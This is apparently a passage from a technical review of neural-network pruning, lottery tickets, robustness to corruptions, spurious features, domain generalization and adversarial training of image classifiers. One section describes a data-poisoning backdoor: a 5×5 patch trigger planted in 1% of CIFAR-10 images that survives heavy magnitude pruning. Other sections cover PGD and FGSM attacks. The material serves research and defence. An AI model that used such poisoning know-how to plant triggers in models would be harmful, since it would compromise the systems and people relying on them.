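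The table shows its accuracy minus the full network's, in points. (Jordao and colleagues call the CIFAR-C images "adversarial", but they contain ordinary corruptions that nobody computed against a model.)

| Network | Blocks removed | CIFAR-C | CIFAR-10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 1 | +1.13 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-32 | 3 | −0.05 | −1.15 |
| ResNet-32 | 4 | +1.61 | −0.65 |
| ResNet-56 | 3 | +0.59 | +0.70 |
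| ResNet-56 | 4 | +3.73 | +1.75 |
| ResNet-56 | 5 | −0.16 | +0.70 |
| ResNet-56 | 12 | +1.98 | −1.95 |

Five of the fourteen results are losses. The deeper ResNet-56 did better on the new photographs of CIFAR-10.2 until 12 of its 27 blocks were removed, while ResNet-32 never improved on them. Jordao and colleagues suggest that shallow networks may yield tickets that generalize less well, and say they found no pattern in the weaker results.

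Chance could explain most of this variation. On ResNet-56, removing a fifth block turned a gain of 3.73 points on CIFAR-C into a loss of 0.16, for no apparent reason. The CIFAR-10.2 differences are all multiples of 0.05 points, which is consistent with a test set of 2,000 images. If the full and shallower networks differ in correctness on 10% of those images, the standard error of the accuracy difference is $\sqrt{0.1/2000}$, or 0.7 points. Only the differences of +1.75 and −1.95 are more than two standard errors from zero. The average gain of 1.3 points on CIFAR-C may be real, but these results are too uneven to support the claim that such tickets suit safety-critical uses.

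### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Three explanations for the disagreement remain plausible. Networks with few weights to spare for their task lose robustness sooner, unsuitable procedures do serious damage at high sparsity, and measuring by prune potential turns a failure on noise into a large overall loss. Sparsity alone does not explain the disagreement, since studies on both sides include 95% sparse networks.

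The surviving explanations overlap because each study changed several things at once. An experiment on ResNet-18 and WideResNet-18-2 could pull them apart, because the wide version has four times as many weights. One would train both on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and prune them to 80% and 95% sparsity with one-round fine-tuning, weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding. The comparisons to look at are these:

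| If the change in corruption accuracy depends on | One should find |
|---|---|
| sparsity | the same change in both networks at 95% |
| the number of weights left | the same change in the wide network at 95% and the ordinary one at 80% |
| the size of the starting network | a better result for the wide network at 95% than for the ordinary one at 80% |
| the difficulty of the task | a bigger loss on CIFAR-100 for the same network, sparsity and method |
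| the procedure | a gap between fine-tuning and rewinding that persists in every row above |

The experiment would need two dense controls, one trained independently in the ordinary way and one trained with the same repeated learning-rate cycles as the pruned networks. A few small dense networks would provide a reference line for effective robustness. Reporting results for each of the fifteen corruptions separately would let readers compute all three measures from the same networks.

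Three runs per setting are too few when averages for dense networks can differ by 0.67 points, and ten would be better. Thirteen rounds of pruning pass through 80% sparsity on the way to 95%, so one sequence of 2,084 epochs covers both sparsity levels. Ten runs of each of two rewinding methods on four combinations of network and dataset would take 166,720 epochs, or about a thousand ordinary training runs.

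On ImageNet, Renda and colleagues used learning-rate rewinding to prune a ResNet-50 to about 83% sparsity without losing clean accuracy. Comparing such a network on ImageNet-C with one pruned gradually to the same sparsity would show whether gradual pruning or ImageNet itself caused the heavy losses on noise that Hooker and colleagues found.

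## Whether pruning can remove the features that fail under shift

Some shifts, such as fog and noise, make an object harder to see, while others change what usually appears around it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, give the example of a network that learns to tell desert foxes from cats. If nearly every fox in the training photographs stands on sand and nearly every cat sits in a house, the network can do well by recognizing sand, but it will then mislabel a fox in a house. Sand is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but not in later data. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, because it predicts the label in both.

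Pruning might help with this problem in a way it cannot help with noise. If some weights detect sand and others detect the shape of a fox, deleting the sand weights would leave a network that relies on shape. This works only if the two sets of weights are separable and one can find the sand weights without many images of foxes in houses.

### The functional lottery ticket

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues claim in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (2021) that even a network that relies on spurious features contains subnetworks that don't. Their functional lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a full network contains a subnetwork that outperforms it on data from a different distribution. Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis only requires a subnetwork to match the full network on the original distribution.

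The main test uses a ten-class set of handwritten digits, FullColoredMNIST, in which colour is a spurious clue to the digit. The search for a subnetwork works as follows:

1. Train the full network on the biased data, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight $i$ a score $\theta_i$. The weight stays in the network with probability $\sigma(\theta_i)=1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$.
3. At each step, draw a random mask from these probabilities and run the masked network.
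4. Update the scores, but not the weights, to reduce the error and the number of weights kept.
5. At the end, keep every weight whose score is above zero, which means a probability above one half.

Drawing a zero or a one has no useful gradient, so step 3 uses a smooth substitute called the Gumbel-sigmoid trick. With $u_i$ a random number between 0 and 1, the mask entry is

$$m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_i+\log u_i-\log(1-u_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

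As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, $m_i$ approaches either 0 or 1, and it approaches 1 with probability exactly $\sigma(\theta_i)$.

Zhang and colleagues turn this search into a training method, Modular Risk Minimization. After the search, it resets the surviving weights to their initial values and retrains them. The result has the same form as an ordinary lottery ticket, but its mask is based on a learned score rather than weight magnitude.

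The evidence that an unbiased subnetwork exists comes from a search that used data distributed like the *test* data, in which colour no longer reveals the digit. Such data would not normally be available. The training method has an "oracle" version, which uses information about the test domain during the search, and an ordinary version, which does not.

The existence claim has another weakness, which is that searching for a mask is a kind of training. Ramanujan and colleagues found accurate subnetworks inside networks with random weights, so a search that uses unbiased digits could produce a subnetwork that recognizes digits even if the biased network had learned nothing about their shapes. Running the same search on random weights would show how much of the subnetwork's accuracy comes from what the biased network had learned.

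### Why biased data gives the search little to go on

Park and colleagues argue that the search is likely to fail when it has only biased data. To illustrate with an invented example, suppose a linear classifier has one shape feature with weight 1 and three background features with weight 0.5 each. The shape feature always matches the label, while each background feature matches it 99.5% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test.

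| Weights kept | Error in training | Error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 1 in 8 million | 12.5% |
| Shape only | 0 | 0 |
| Background only | 1 in 13,000 | 50% |

The three masks have very different test errors, but telling them apart would take an enormous training set. A penalty on the number of weights would favour the right mask here, because shape needs one weight and background needs three. In a real network, the same penalty could easily favour the wrong mask, since recognizing a fox probably takes far more weights than recognizing sand.

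Their theorem covers this kind of classifier with any number of background features, each matching the label with probability $p$. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_i$ be the probabilities that the mask keeps the shape weight and the $i$-th background weight, and let $\alpha_i$ be the ratio of that background weight to the shape weight. The training error is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2\big(\pi_0+(2p-1)\sum_i\alpha_i\pi_i\big)^2}{4\sum_i\alpha_i^2+1}\right)$$

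At test time $p=\tfrac12$, so the term containing the background weights vanishes. Keeping these weights therefore lowers the bound on training error but does not change the bound on test error.

The theorem describes a tendency and does not predict error rates. Its bound on test error is never below $2e^{-2}$, or about 27%, even for a classifier that uses only shape and makes no mistakes.

The theorem also suggests fixing this by mixing in counterexamples, such as foxes in houses, until the background matches the label only half the time. Counterexamples must then make up a share $1-1/(2p)$ of the mixture, which is just under half when $p=0.995$.

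### Finding the counterexamples

Collecting that many counterexamples is often impractical, so Park and colleagues try to identify the few already in the training set and use them repeatedly. Their method, Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning, has four steps:

1. Train a separate network with a loss that emphasizes the images it already finds easy. This network should learn the shortcut, so treat the training images that it gets wrong as counterexamples.
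2. Train the main network in the ordinary way and freeze its weights.
3. Learn a mask as Zhang and colleagues do, but oversample the counterexamples. Add a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for representing a counterexample and an ordinary image of the same class in similar ways.
4. Delete the weights outside the mask and fine-tune the rest from their *trained* values.

The table compares this with ordinary training and with Zhang and colleagues' method, as rerun by Park and colleagues without the oracle. Test accuracy is on balanced data, except on Biased FFHQ, a set of face photographs, where it is on counterexamples only. (In this Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class mostly appears with one type of corruption during training, so it is a different test from CIFAR-10-C.)

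| Dataset | Counterexamples in training | Ordinary training | Zhang and colleagues | Best other method without bias labels | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 62.4% | 61.0% | 86.7% | 93.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 22.0% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 49.2% | 56.2% |
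| Biased FFHQ | 0.5% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 60.4% |

Modular Risk Minimization never beat ordinary training by more than 2.5 points in these experiments, so an unbiased subnetwork was of little use without a way to find it.

An ablation on Colored MNIST with 1% counterexamples separates the effect of pruning from that of oversampling. All six versions use an optimizer that gives a lower baseline than the one in the main results.

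| Oversampling in fine-tuning | Contrastive loss | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 43.1% | 50.3% |
| yes | no | 73.2% | 84.8% |
| yes | yes | 79.3% | 88.0% |

Pruning helps in every row, by 7 to 12 points, but oversampling without pruning gains 30 points. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, pruning raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 67.9% to 79.3%, while JTT, a method that uses no pruning, reached 76.8%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which images are counterexamples, and the mask contributes less.

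The guesses in step 1 can be poor. On Biased FFHQ, only 31% of the flagged images were true counterexamples, and the method flagged 31% of the counterexamples in the training set. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% counterexamples, the share of correct flags fell from 86% to 20% with a cruder detector, and balanced accuracy fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Park and colleagues also chose the best Biased FFHQ model by its balanced accuracy, so that result still relied on some knowledge of unbiased data.

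In the Colored MNIST experiments, resetting the surviving weights to their starting values, as lottery tickets require, limited the gain. Fine-tuning from the trained values worked better and substantially improved accuracy in only a few iterations, so the successful subnetworks are not winning tickets.

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, avoid guessing by requiring a label for the spurious feature on every training image. They freeze the network, delete whole neurons or filters, and penalize masks that let an auxiliary classifier predict the spurious feature from the network's internal representation. They also weight each image by the inverse of its group's size. With ten classes and 0.5% counterexamples, each counterexample counts 1,791 times as much as an ordinary image, so a few mislabelled images could strongly affect the mask.

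Reweighting cannot help when the training data contain no counterexamples to the spurious correlation. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports a test of Modular Risk Minimization on two-part images in which the spurious part predicted the training label perfectly. The subnetworks did no better than chance once that part became random. The paper attributes this to the network ignoring the other part entirely, so that it contained no unbiased subnetwork. That is plausible, but even if an unbiased subnetwork had existed, nothing in the training data would have led the search to prefer it.

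### Pruning the weights on which domains disagree

Another source of information is training data from several domains. A feature that helps on photographs and hurts on cartoons is a natural candidate for deletion. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, turn this idea into a score for each weight. Let $g_k[w]$ be the gradient of the loss on domain $k$ with respect to weight $w$, whose sign indicates whether that domain would raise or lower the weight. With $K$ training domains, the score averages the sign agreement over all pairs:

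$$S[w]=-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{m<n}\text{sign}(g_m[w])\,\text{sign}(g_n[w])$$

A score of −1 means all domains agree. The method smooths the score over time and subtracts $\alpha S[w]$ from the weight's learned mask score, so agreement makes the weight more likely to survive. The network's weights stay frozen throughout, with no fine-tuning afterwards.

With three training domains, the score can take only two values on the −1 to +1 scale that Sazdar and colleagues describe (ignoring zero gradients). If all three gradient signs match, it is −1. If one differs, one pair agrees and two disagree, which gives +1/3. The method can therefore protect a weight three times as strongly as it can penalize one. If the signs were random, all three would match a quarter of the time and the score would average zero, so the smoothing has to separate real agreement from chance.

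The experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and five benchmarks. Each run trained on all but one domain and tested on the domain left out. PACS has four domains and 7 classes, and OfficeHome has four domains and 65 classes. The magnitude-pruning columns show the results of deleting the smallest weights without retraining.

| Sparsity | PACS | PACS, magnitude pruning | OfficeHome | OfficeHome, magnitude pruning | Average of five benchmarks |
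|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.7% | 84.4% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 65.7% |
| 40% | 87.8% | 84.3% | 69.9% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 87.2% | 82.3% | 65.9% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| 80% | 86.0% | 46.9% | 62.3% | 17.8% | 62.2% |

At 80% sparsity, the pruned network matched the dense one on PACS and lost 5.4 points on OfficeHome. Any gain on PACS is of uncertain size because the paper gives two accuracies for the dense network, 85.7% and 84.4%. According to the paper's introduction, a network at 80% sparsity keeps over 98% of the dense network's accuracy in new domains. That holds for PACS and DomainNet, but the average over all five benchmarks is 94.7%.

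Magnitude pruning is a weak baseline here because it involves no training after pruning, while Domain-Aware Pruning trains its mask for up to 100,000 steps. A better control is the same mask training with $\alpha=0$, which ignores domain disagreement. Sazdar and colleagues found that the two versions were nearly indistinguishable at low sparsity and diverged as sparsity rose. The domain score therefore seems to limit the damage at high sparsity, while the gains at low sparsity probably come mostly from learning a mask at all.

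### The attack tests

Sazdar and colleagues also attacked the 80% sparse network and the dense one with FGSM and PGD. The table shows accuracy in the left-out domain under PGD, the stronger of the two attacks. Neither network had adversarial training.

| Limit $\epsilon$ | PACS, dense | PACS, sparse | OfficeHome, dense | OfficeHome, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 61.7% | 75.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% |
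| 1/255 | 46.1% | 65.0% | 24.8% | 36.1% |
| 2/255 | 24.4% | 46.2% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| 4/255 | 11.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| 8/255 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

These attacks were fairly weak. PGD took five steps at the two smallest limits and ten at the others, with each step half the size of the limit. Sazdar and colleagues did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so they could have missed uninformative gradients. The results do pass two basic checks, since PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every limit and accuracy fell nearly to zero at the largest one. A stronger attack could still shrink the gaps considerably.

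Even if the sparse network's advantage against very small perturbations is real, it disappears at 8/255, the usual limit on CIFAR-10, so the network is far from a robust ticket. Sazdar and colleagues suggest that weights sensitive to the domain may also be the ones that attacks exploit, though they acknowledge that domain sensitivity and vulnerability to attack are distinct quantities. Attacking the $\alpha=0$ version at the same sparsity would directly test that suggestion.

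### The learning rate as a common cause

A network could be both easy to prune and robust to spurious features without either property causing the other. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that raising the learning rate of ordinary training increases both. They tested this on synthetic tasks, biased image sets such as Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, and the more natural CelebA and Waterbirds (land and water birds on land or water backgrounds).

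One study measures how easy a network is to prune by deleting a share $\kappa$ of its neurons or filters and dividing its balanced test accuracy afterwards by its accuracy before. A network that falls from 80% to 60% has a ratio of 0.75. The network's score is the sum of these ratios for $\kappa=0.1,0.2,\dots,0.9$. Large learning rates compared favourably with other training settings and regularization methods at improving both this score and robustness.

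The proposed mechanism involves counterexamples that the network gets wrong with high confidence when the learning rate is large. This fits how cross-entropy loss works. An image whose true label gets a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.9, and one whose true label gets 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. A network that has confidently learned to associate sand with foxes therefore has a high loss on each image of a fox in a house, and large steps may let those few images change what it relies on.

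If high learning rates favour robust features, some of the gain on corrupted images that Diffenderfer and colleagues found with learning-rate rewinding could come from its repeated return to a high rate rather than from deleting weights.

The learning rate can't explain all of the evidence for pruning, though. In Park and colleagues' ablation, the pruned and unpruned versions started from the same trained weights, so the 7 to 12 point difference between them must come from the mask or from what happened afterwards.

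### A planted feature that outlasts the real ones

Most of the methods so far try to steer the mask away from spurious features, but ordinary magnitude pruning does not. An experiment on poisoned data in *Quarantine* (2022) shows what such pruning can keep. Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted a trigger in 1% of the training images. On CIFAR-10 the trigger was a 5 × 5 patch in the upper right corner, and the attack trained the network to assign any image containing it to class 1. The patch is an extreme spurious feature because it always appears with the same label in the training data.

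They then ran iterative magnitude pruning on the poisoned data, but kept the trained weights at the final sparsity instead of resetting them. Below 90% sparsity, the pruned networks kept both their clean accuracy and their response to the trigger, so pruning did not remove the planted feature at the sparsities where people normally use tickets. Above 99%, the networks lost clean accuracy but still responded to the trigger. In one ResNet-20 experiment, clean accuracy fell to 11.38%, close to chance for ten classes, while 94.49% of images with the trigger still got the attacker's label.

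These two numbers alone don't prove that the network still detects the patch, because a network that labeled almost everything class 1 would also score about 10% on clean images and close to 100% on triggered ones. Reconstructing the trigger, by searching for the smallest pattern that makes a network give a chosen label, provides better evidence. On ResNet-20, patterns reconstructed from the sparse network succeeded as attacks in 91% to 99.8% of cases, against 10% to 71% for those from the dense network. A network that always gave the same label would have needed no pattern, so it should not have yielded good copies of the trigger.

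Chen and colleagues conclude that the trigger is encoded mostly in the pattern of surviving connections, because ten steps of fine-tuning weakened the response. This result seems to support the opposite conclusion, since fine-tuning changes only the values of the weights and not the pattern of connections. A response that weakens under fine-tuning must therefore depend on those values.

The trigger probably lasts so long because it is simple. Detecting a fixed patch in a fixed place takes far fewer connections than telling ten kinds of object apart, and a ResNet-20 of the usual size has only about 2,700 weights left at 99% sparsity. How often a feature appears in training doesn't seem to decide whether it survives, since the patch appeared in only one training image in a hundred. If simplicity does, heavy magnitude pruning would tend to favour shortcuts such as colour and background over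 shape, the opposite of what a functional lottery ticket needs.

The methods that choose masks more carefully would also struggle with a planted trigger. Every patched image in the poisoned training set is labelled class 1, so Park and colleagues' method would have no counterexamples to oversample. If the attacker poisoned every training domain in the same way, Domain-Aware Pruning would keep the weights that detect the patch, because their scores would be consistent across domains.

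## Whether winning tickets exist under adversarial training

A ticket found and trained on clean images alone offers almost no protection against attack, because the dense network it matches offers almost none. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, trained dense networks of five widths on clean images and attacked them with PGD. On MNIST, accuracy on clean digits ranged from 98.25% to 99.31%, but accuracy under attack was 0.00% at every width. On CIFAR-10, every ResNet also scored 0.00% under attack, and the best of the smaller LeNet networks scored 0.93%.

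Pruning does not make networks trained without adversarial training robust. Sazdar and colleagues' sparse network, for example, lost its advantage at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviews earlier experiments without adversarial training. Wang, Ding and co-authors (2018) found that neither dense nor pruned networks withstood PGD. Guo and co-authors (2018) and Jordao and Pedrini (2021) found that pruning made networks harder to fool, but they did not test against PGD.

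Studies of adversarial tickets therefore train the surviving weights on attacked images and compare them with a dense network trained the same way.

### A negative result on small networks

Adversarial training seems to need a larger network than ordinary training. It has to put each image and the whole box of permitted perturbations around it on the correct side of a boundary between classes, while ordinary training only has to do this for the image. A straight boundary can separate two images and still cut through the boxes around them, and a boundary that avoids every box may need many more bends.

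Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this account. They widened a ResNet in steps from one sixteenth of the standard ResNet-18 width to the full width. With ordinary training, clean accuracy rose from 84.23% to 94.80%. With adversarial training, it rose from 57.16% to 82.71%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 34.40% to 49.31%.

If robustness requires that many weights, a sparse network might be unable to learn it. Ye and colleagues tested the lottery ticket hypothesis on MNIST with a LeNet whose layers all scale with a width $w$. At $w=1$ its two convolutional layers have only two and four filters, and each doubling of $w$ roughly quadruples the number of weights. They gave small networks starting values inherited from a larger, adversarially trained network, then trained the small networks adversarially. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD. The last column shows results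 for their own method, which prunes during adversarial training.

| Width of the small network | Trained from scratch | Start inherited from width 8 | Start inherited from width 16 | Pruned from width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 97.31 / 92.16 |
| 2 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 97.36 / 90.19 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 98.31 / 93.93 |
| 4 | 98.15 / 91.38 | 98.64 / 94.66 | 98.42 / 91.63 | 98.87 / 94.27 |
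| 8 | 98.85 / 93.51 | – | 98.96 / 95.49 | – |

A network that always answers "1" gets 11.35% accuracy, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones. Small networks repeatedly ended up doing this. Starting values from widths 2 and 4 also failed in every case. Ye and colleagues conclude that the lottery ticket hypothesis needs more careful study in the adversarial setting. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that training a small model from scratch cannot give both robustness and high accuracy, even with an inherited initialization.

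The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong. Ye and colleagues state that they used no pruning in it. The small network is an ordinary dense network with fewer filters, so its connections were not selected by anything like iterative magnitude pruning, whereas Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis concerns a well-chosen mask. The results are also mixed. A width-2 network that failed when trained from scratch succeeded with values inherited from width 8. The width-8 network that inherited from width 16 had about a quarter of the width-16 network's weights, but came within 0.06 points of its accuracy on clean digits (99.02%) and beat it under attack (94.65%). It would have counted as a robust ticket if it had been a sparse subnetwork.

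Luck may explain part of the pattern. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of drawing random starting weights for the width-1 network, with several optimizers and ten random seeds for each. Only two combinations produced networks that did not give the same answer for every input, and those networks were still much less accurate than the pruned one.

Their pruning method uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into two easier ones:

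1. Keep a second copy $z$ of the weights $\theta$ that always obeys the size limit, and a running total $u$ of the disagreement between the copies.
2. Train $\theta$ on attacked images, with an added penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z+u\|^2$ that pulls it towards $z$.
3. Set $z$ to the permitted weights nearest to $\theta+u$, which means keeping the largest filters and zeroing the rest.
4. Add $\theta-z$ to $u$, so that a lasting disagreement produces a stronger pull, and return to step 2.

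The width-1 network that came out of this process reached 92.16% accuracy under attack, so a network of that size can represent a robust classifier, even though training from scratch did not find one. The claim that robustness needs capacity can mean that a small network cannot represent a robust classifier, or that training needs spare weights to find one. The MNIST failures support only the second meaning. The effect was milder in the CIFAR-10 ResNets, where the smallest network could be trained from scratch without collapsing, but pruning down from the full width still beat it by 7.0 points on clean images and 3.6 under attack.

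### Three replies

Cosentino and co-authors (2019) searched for adversarial tickets in small fully connected networks on MNIST by repeated adversarial training and pruning. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) credits them with finding tickets in simple models without harming robustness. However, *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) reports 91.14% accuracy under attack for a dense network and 60.14% for Cosentino and co-authors' method with about half the weights removed. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, and the comparison has a single dense baseline, so some of the gap may come from a difference in training.

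Li and colleagues repeated Ye and colleagues' test with an actual mask. They took a network with two convolutional layers, trained it adversarially on MNIST, removed 80% of its weights in one round, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again on attacked images. The retrained network gave every image the same label, and its accuracy was 11.42%. When they repeated these steps on MNIST with the much larger VGG-16, the ticket worked. They attribute the difference to capacity, and say that pruned small models become unstable during adversarial training.

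Li and colleagues also found tickets for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The dense network reached 77.21% accuracy on clean images and 44.78% under attack after 100 epochs. A ticket at 80% sparsity reached 77.60% and 45.20% after 80 epochs, which narrowly meets the definition of a robust ticket. Reporting the best test figures from each training run slightly weakens this evidence, because it inflates both networks' results and the two figures for a network may come from different epochs.

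Wang and colleagues also found tickets, but they attribute the earlier failure to the pruning procedure. They say Ye and colleagues pruned layer by layer, which can leave a small layer with too few weights, creating a bottleneck. Their own search prunes globally, so it can remove more weights from large layers and fewer from small ones. It trains on attacked images for only one epoch before each of up to four rounds of pruning, then resets the weights. The next table shows each ticket's accuracy minus the dense network's, in percentage points, on clean images and then under a 100-step PGD attack.

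| Dataset | Network | 60% sparsity | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | +1.5 / +0.9 | +0.7 / +0.5 | +0.3 / +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | +1.2 / −1.4 | −1.4 / −1.2 | −12.6 / −2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | −1.8 / +0.3 | +1.5 / +0.1 | +1.3 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | +2.2 / +0.4 | +1.7 / −0.3 | −1.1 / +0.1 |

Wang and colleagues describe both CIFAR-10 networks as showing no noticeable loss up to 80% sparsity. By the stricter definition, VGG16 has robust tickets at all three sparsities on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 has none. Many of the margins are smaller than the variation one would expect between training runs. (The 90% ResNet-18 ticket's clean accuracy, 70.29%, reappears in their results at 95% sparsity, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.)

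### Capacity or procedure

Layer-by-layer pruning cannot explain Ye and colleagues' results, because they did no pruning when they tested inherited starting values. A weaker version of the argument is still possible. Their small networks shrink every layer by the same factor, which leaves only two filters in the first layer of the width-1 network, and that could also be a bottleneck. But widening the layer would fix this, so this version is close to the capacity argument.

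Li and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because they changed the network and kept the dataset and the pruning method fixed. Their success with a single round of pruning also shows that adversarial tickets can appear without many rounds. Wang and colleagues object that pruning in few rounds did not beat iterative pruning in their experiments. That objection concerns which method gives the better ticket, so it doesn't undermine Li and colleagues' evidence that the tickets exist.

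Wang and colleagues compared layerwise with global pruning in networks that kept their trained weights and then had further adversarial training. For VGG16 at 90% sparsity, layerwise pruning gave 72.1% clean accuracy and 41.98% accuracy under attack, against 79.83% and 44.36% for global pruning. At 30% sparsity the two methods were about a point apart. Layerwise pruning can therefore lower a heavily pruned network's accuracy by several points, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it makes a network answer "1" to everything.

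Wang and colleagues go on to argue that sparsity itself makes a network robust. Their theorem bounds how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. If the score of the predicted class exceeds the score of class $k$ by some margin, an attack has to move the input by at least that margin divided by a number $L_k$. In a network with $d$ layers,

$$L_k\le\|v_c-v_k\|_q\;\|A_1\|_p\,\|A_2\|_p\cdots\|A_{d-1}\|_p$$

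Here $A_1,\dots,A_{d-1}$ are the weight matrices of the layers before the last, and $v_c$ and $v_k$ are the final-layer weights for the predicted class and class $k$. Smaller norms give a larger guaranteed distance. To apply this to pruning, Wang and colleagues set $p=0$, which turns the norm into a count of nonzero weights. But the theorem requires $1/p+1/q=1$ with $q$ equal to 1 or 2, so $p$ can only be infinity or 2. At $p=2$ the norm measures the size of the weights rather than how many there are. For example, four weights of 0.5 have a norm of 1. Deleting two lowers it to 0.71, but if retraining doubles the remaining two, the norm rises to 1.41 and the guarantee is worse than before pruning.

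Another of their experiments fits the capacity argument well. They trained a ticket for 120 epochs, put its weights back into the dense network, reset the missing weights to their initial values and continued adversarial training. For VGG16 with a 90% sparse ticket, this gave 47.54% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.15% for the ticket alone and 44.68% for a dense network trained from scratch. The trained ticket was a better starting point than random weights, and restoring the missing weights improved accuracy further.

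### Cheap masks for expensive training

Li and colleagues were mainly interested in how much computation adversarial training takes. They noticed that tickets found with a low learning rate train unusually fast, and called them boosting tickets. With ordinary training, a VGG-16 boosting ticket reached 91.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs, compared with 88.10% for a standard winning ticket, but the two were level after 100 epochs. They suggest that small early steps keep the pruned network close to the path that the dense network took. In support, they found that the distance between the pruned and dense networks' weights was much smaller for boosting tickets.

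Faster training of the ticket is no use in the ordinary setting, where one has to train the whole dense network first to find the mask. Adversarial training is different because a cheap kind of training can supply the mask:

1. Train the dense network with single-step FGSM attacks.
2. Remove the 80% of weights with the smallest magnitudes.
3. Reset the rest to their starting values.
4. Train them with ten-step PGD attacks, for fewer epochs than usual.

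The dense network from step 1 is not robust to PGD. One such network had 89% accuracy under FGSM and 0.4% under PGD. Yet its mask did about as well as a mask from full PGD training, and both masks did better with their original starting weights than with new random ones. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a ticket does more than pass on what the dense network has learned, since this network had learned nothing useful about resisting PGD.

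They timed the whole process on WideResNet-34-10, a network with 46 million weights, using CIFAR-10.

| | Dense, PGD training | Ticket, 40 epochs | Ticket, 70 epochs | Ticket, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 86.21% | 87.72% | 87.85% | 87.35% |
| 20-step PGD | 50.07% | 50.37% | 50.48% | 49.92% |
| 100-step PGD | 49.32% | 49.28% | 49.58% | 49.11% |
| Finding the mask (seconds) | 0 | 15,462 | 15,462 | 15,462 |
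| Training (seconds) | 134,764 | 54,090 | 94,796 | 137,105 |
| Total relative to dense | 1 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 1.13 |

The reported time saving of up to 49% comes from the 40-epoch ticket (the listed times give 48.4%). This ticket matched the dense network's accuracy under attack and was 1.5 points more accurate on clean images.

All of the saving comes from the shorter schedule. Training the ticket for 100 epochs took slightly longer than fully training the dense network, because ordinary hardware also multiplies by the zeros. The ticket should therefore be compared with a dense network trained for 40 epochs, which Li and colleagues' timing table does not include. Adversarially trained networks often reach their best accuracy under attack well before the end of training, so a shorter dense run might have saved much of the same time.

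### Choosing the mask before training

Shi and colleagues look for the mask without training the dense network at all. They build on the neural tangent kernel, a table with an entry for each pair of images that gives how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Adversarial training takes its steps on attacked images $\tilde X_t$, so they define a mixed tangent kernel that pairs clean images $X$ with attacked ones:

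$$\Theta_t(X,\tilde X_t)=\nabla_\theta f_t(X)\,\nabla_\theta f_t(\tilde X_t)^{\top}$$

With a squared loss, $N$ training images, labels $Y$ and learning rate $\eta$, the outputs on clean images change over time as

$$\frac{df_t(X)}{dt}=-\frac{\eta}{N}\,\Theta_t(X,\tilde X_t)\,\big(f_t(\tilde X_t)-Y\big)$$

Two networks that begin with the same outputs, and whose kernels and outputs on attacked images stay equal, will follow the same path. Shi and colleagues therefore look for a mask $m$ that makes the sparse network resemble the dense one at the start:

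$$\min_m\;\frac1N\big\|f_{\theta_0}(\tilde X_0)-f_{m\odot\theta_0}(\tilde X^s_0)\big\|^2+\frac{\gamma^2}{N^2}\big\|\Theta_0-\Theta^s_0\big\|_F^2$$

The superscript $s$ marks the sparse network's own attacked images and kernel, and $\gamma$ scales the kernel term. The method adjusts a copy of the starting weights to reduce the objective, rebuilding the mask from the copy's largest weights every few steps. It then discards the copy, applies the mask to the original random weights and trains the resulting sparse network adversarially.

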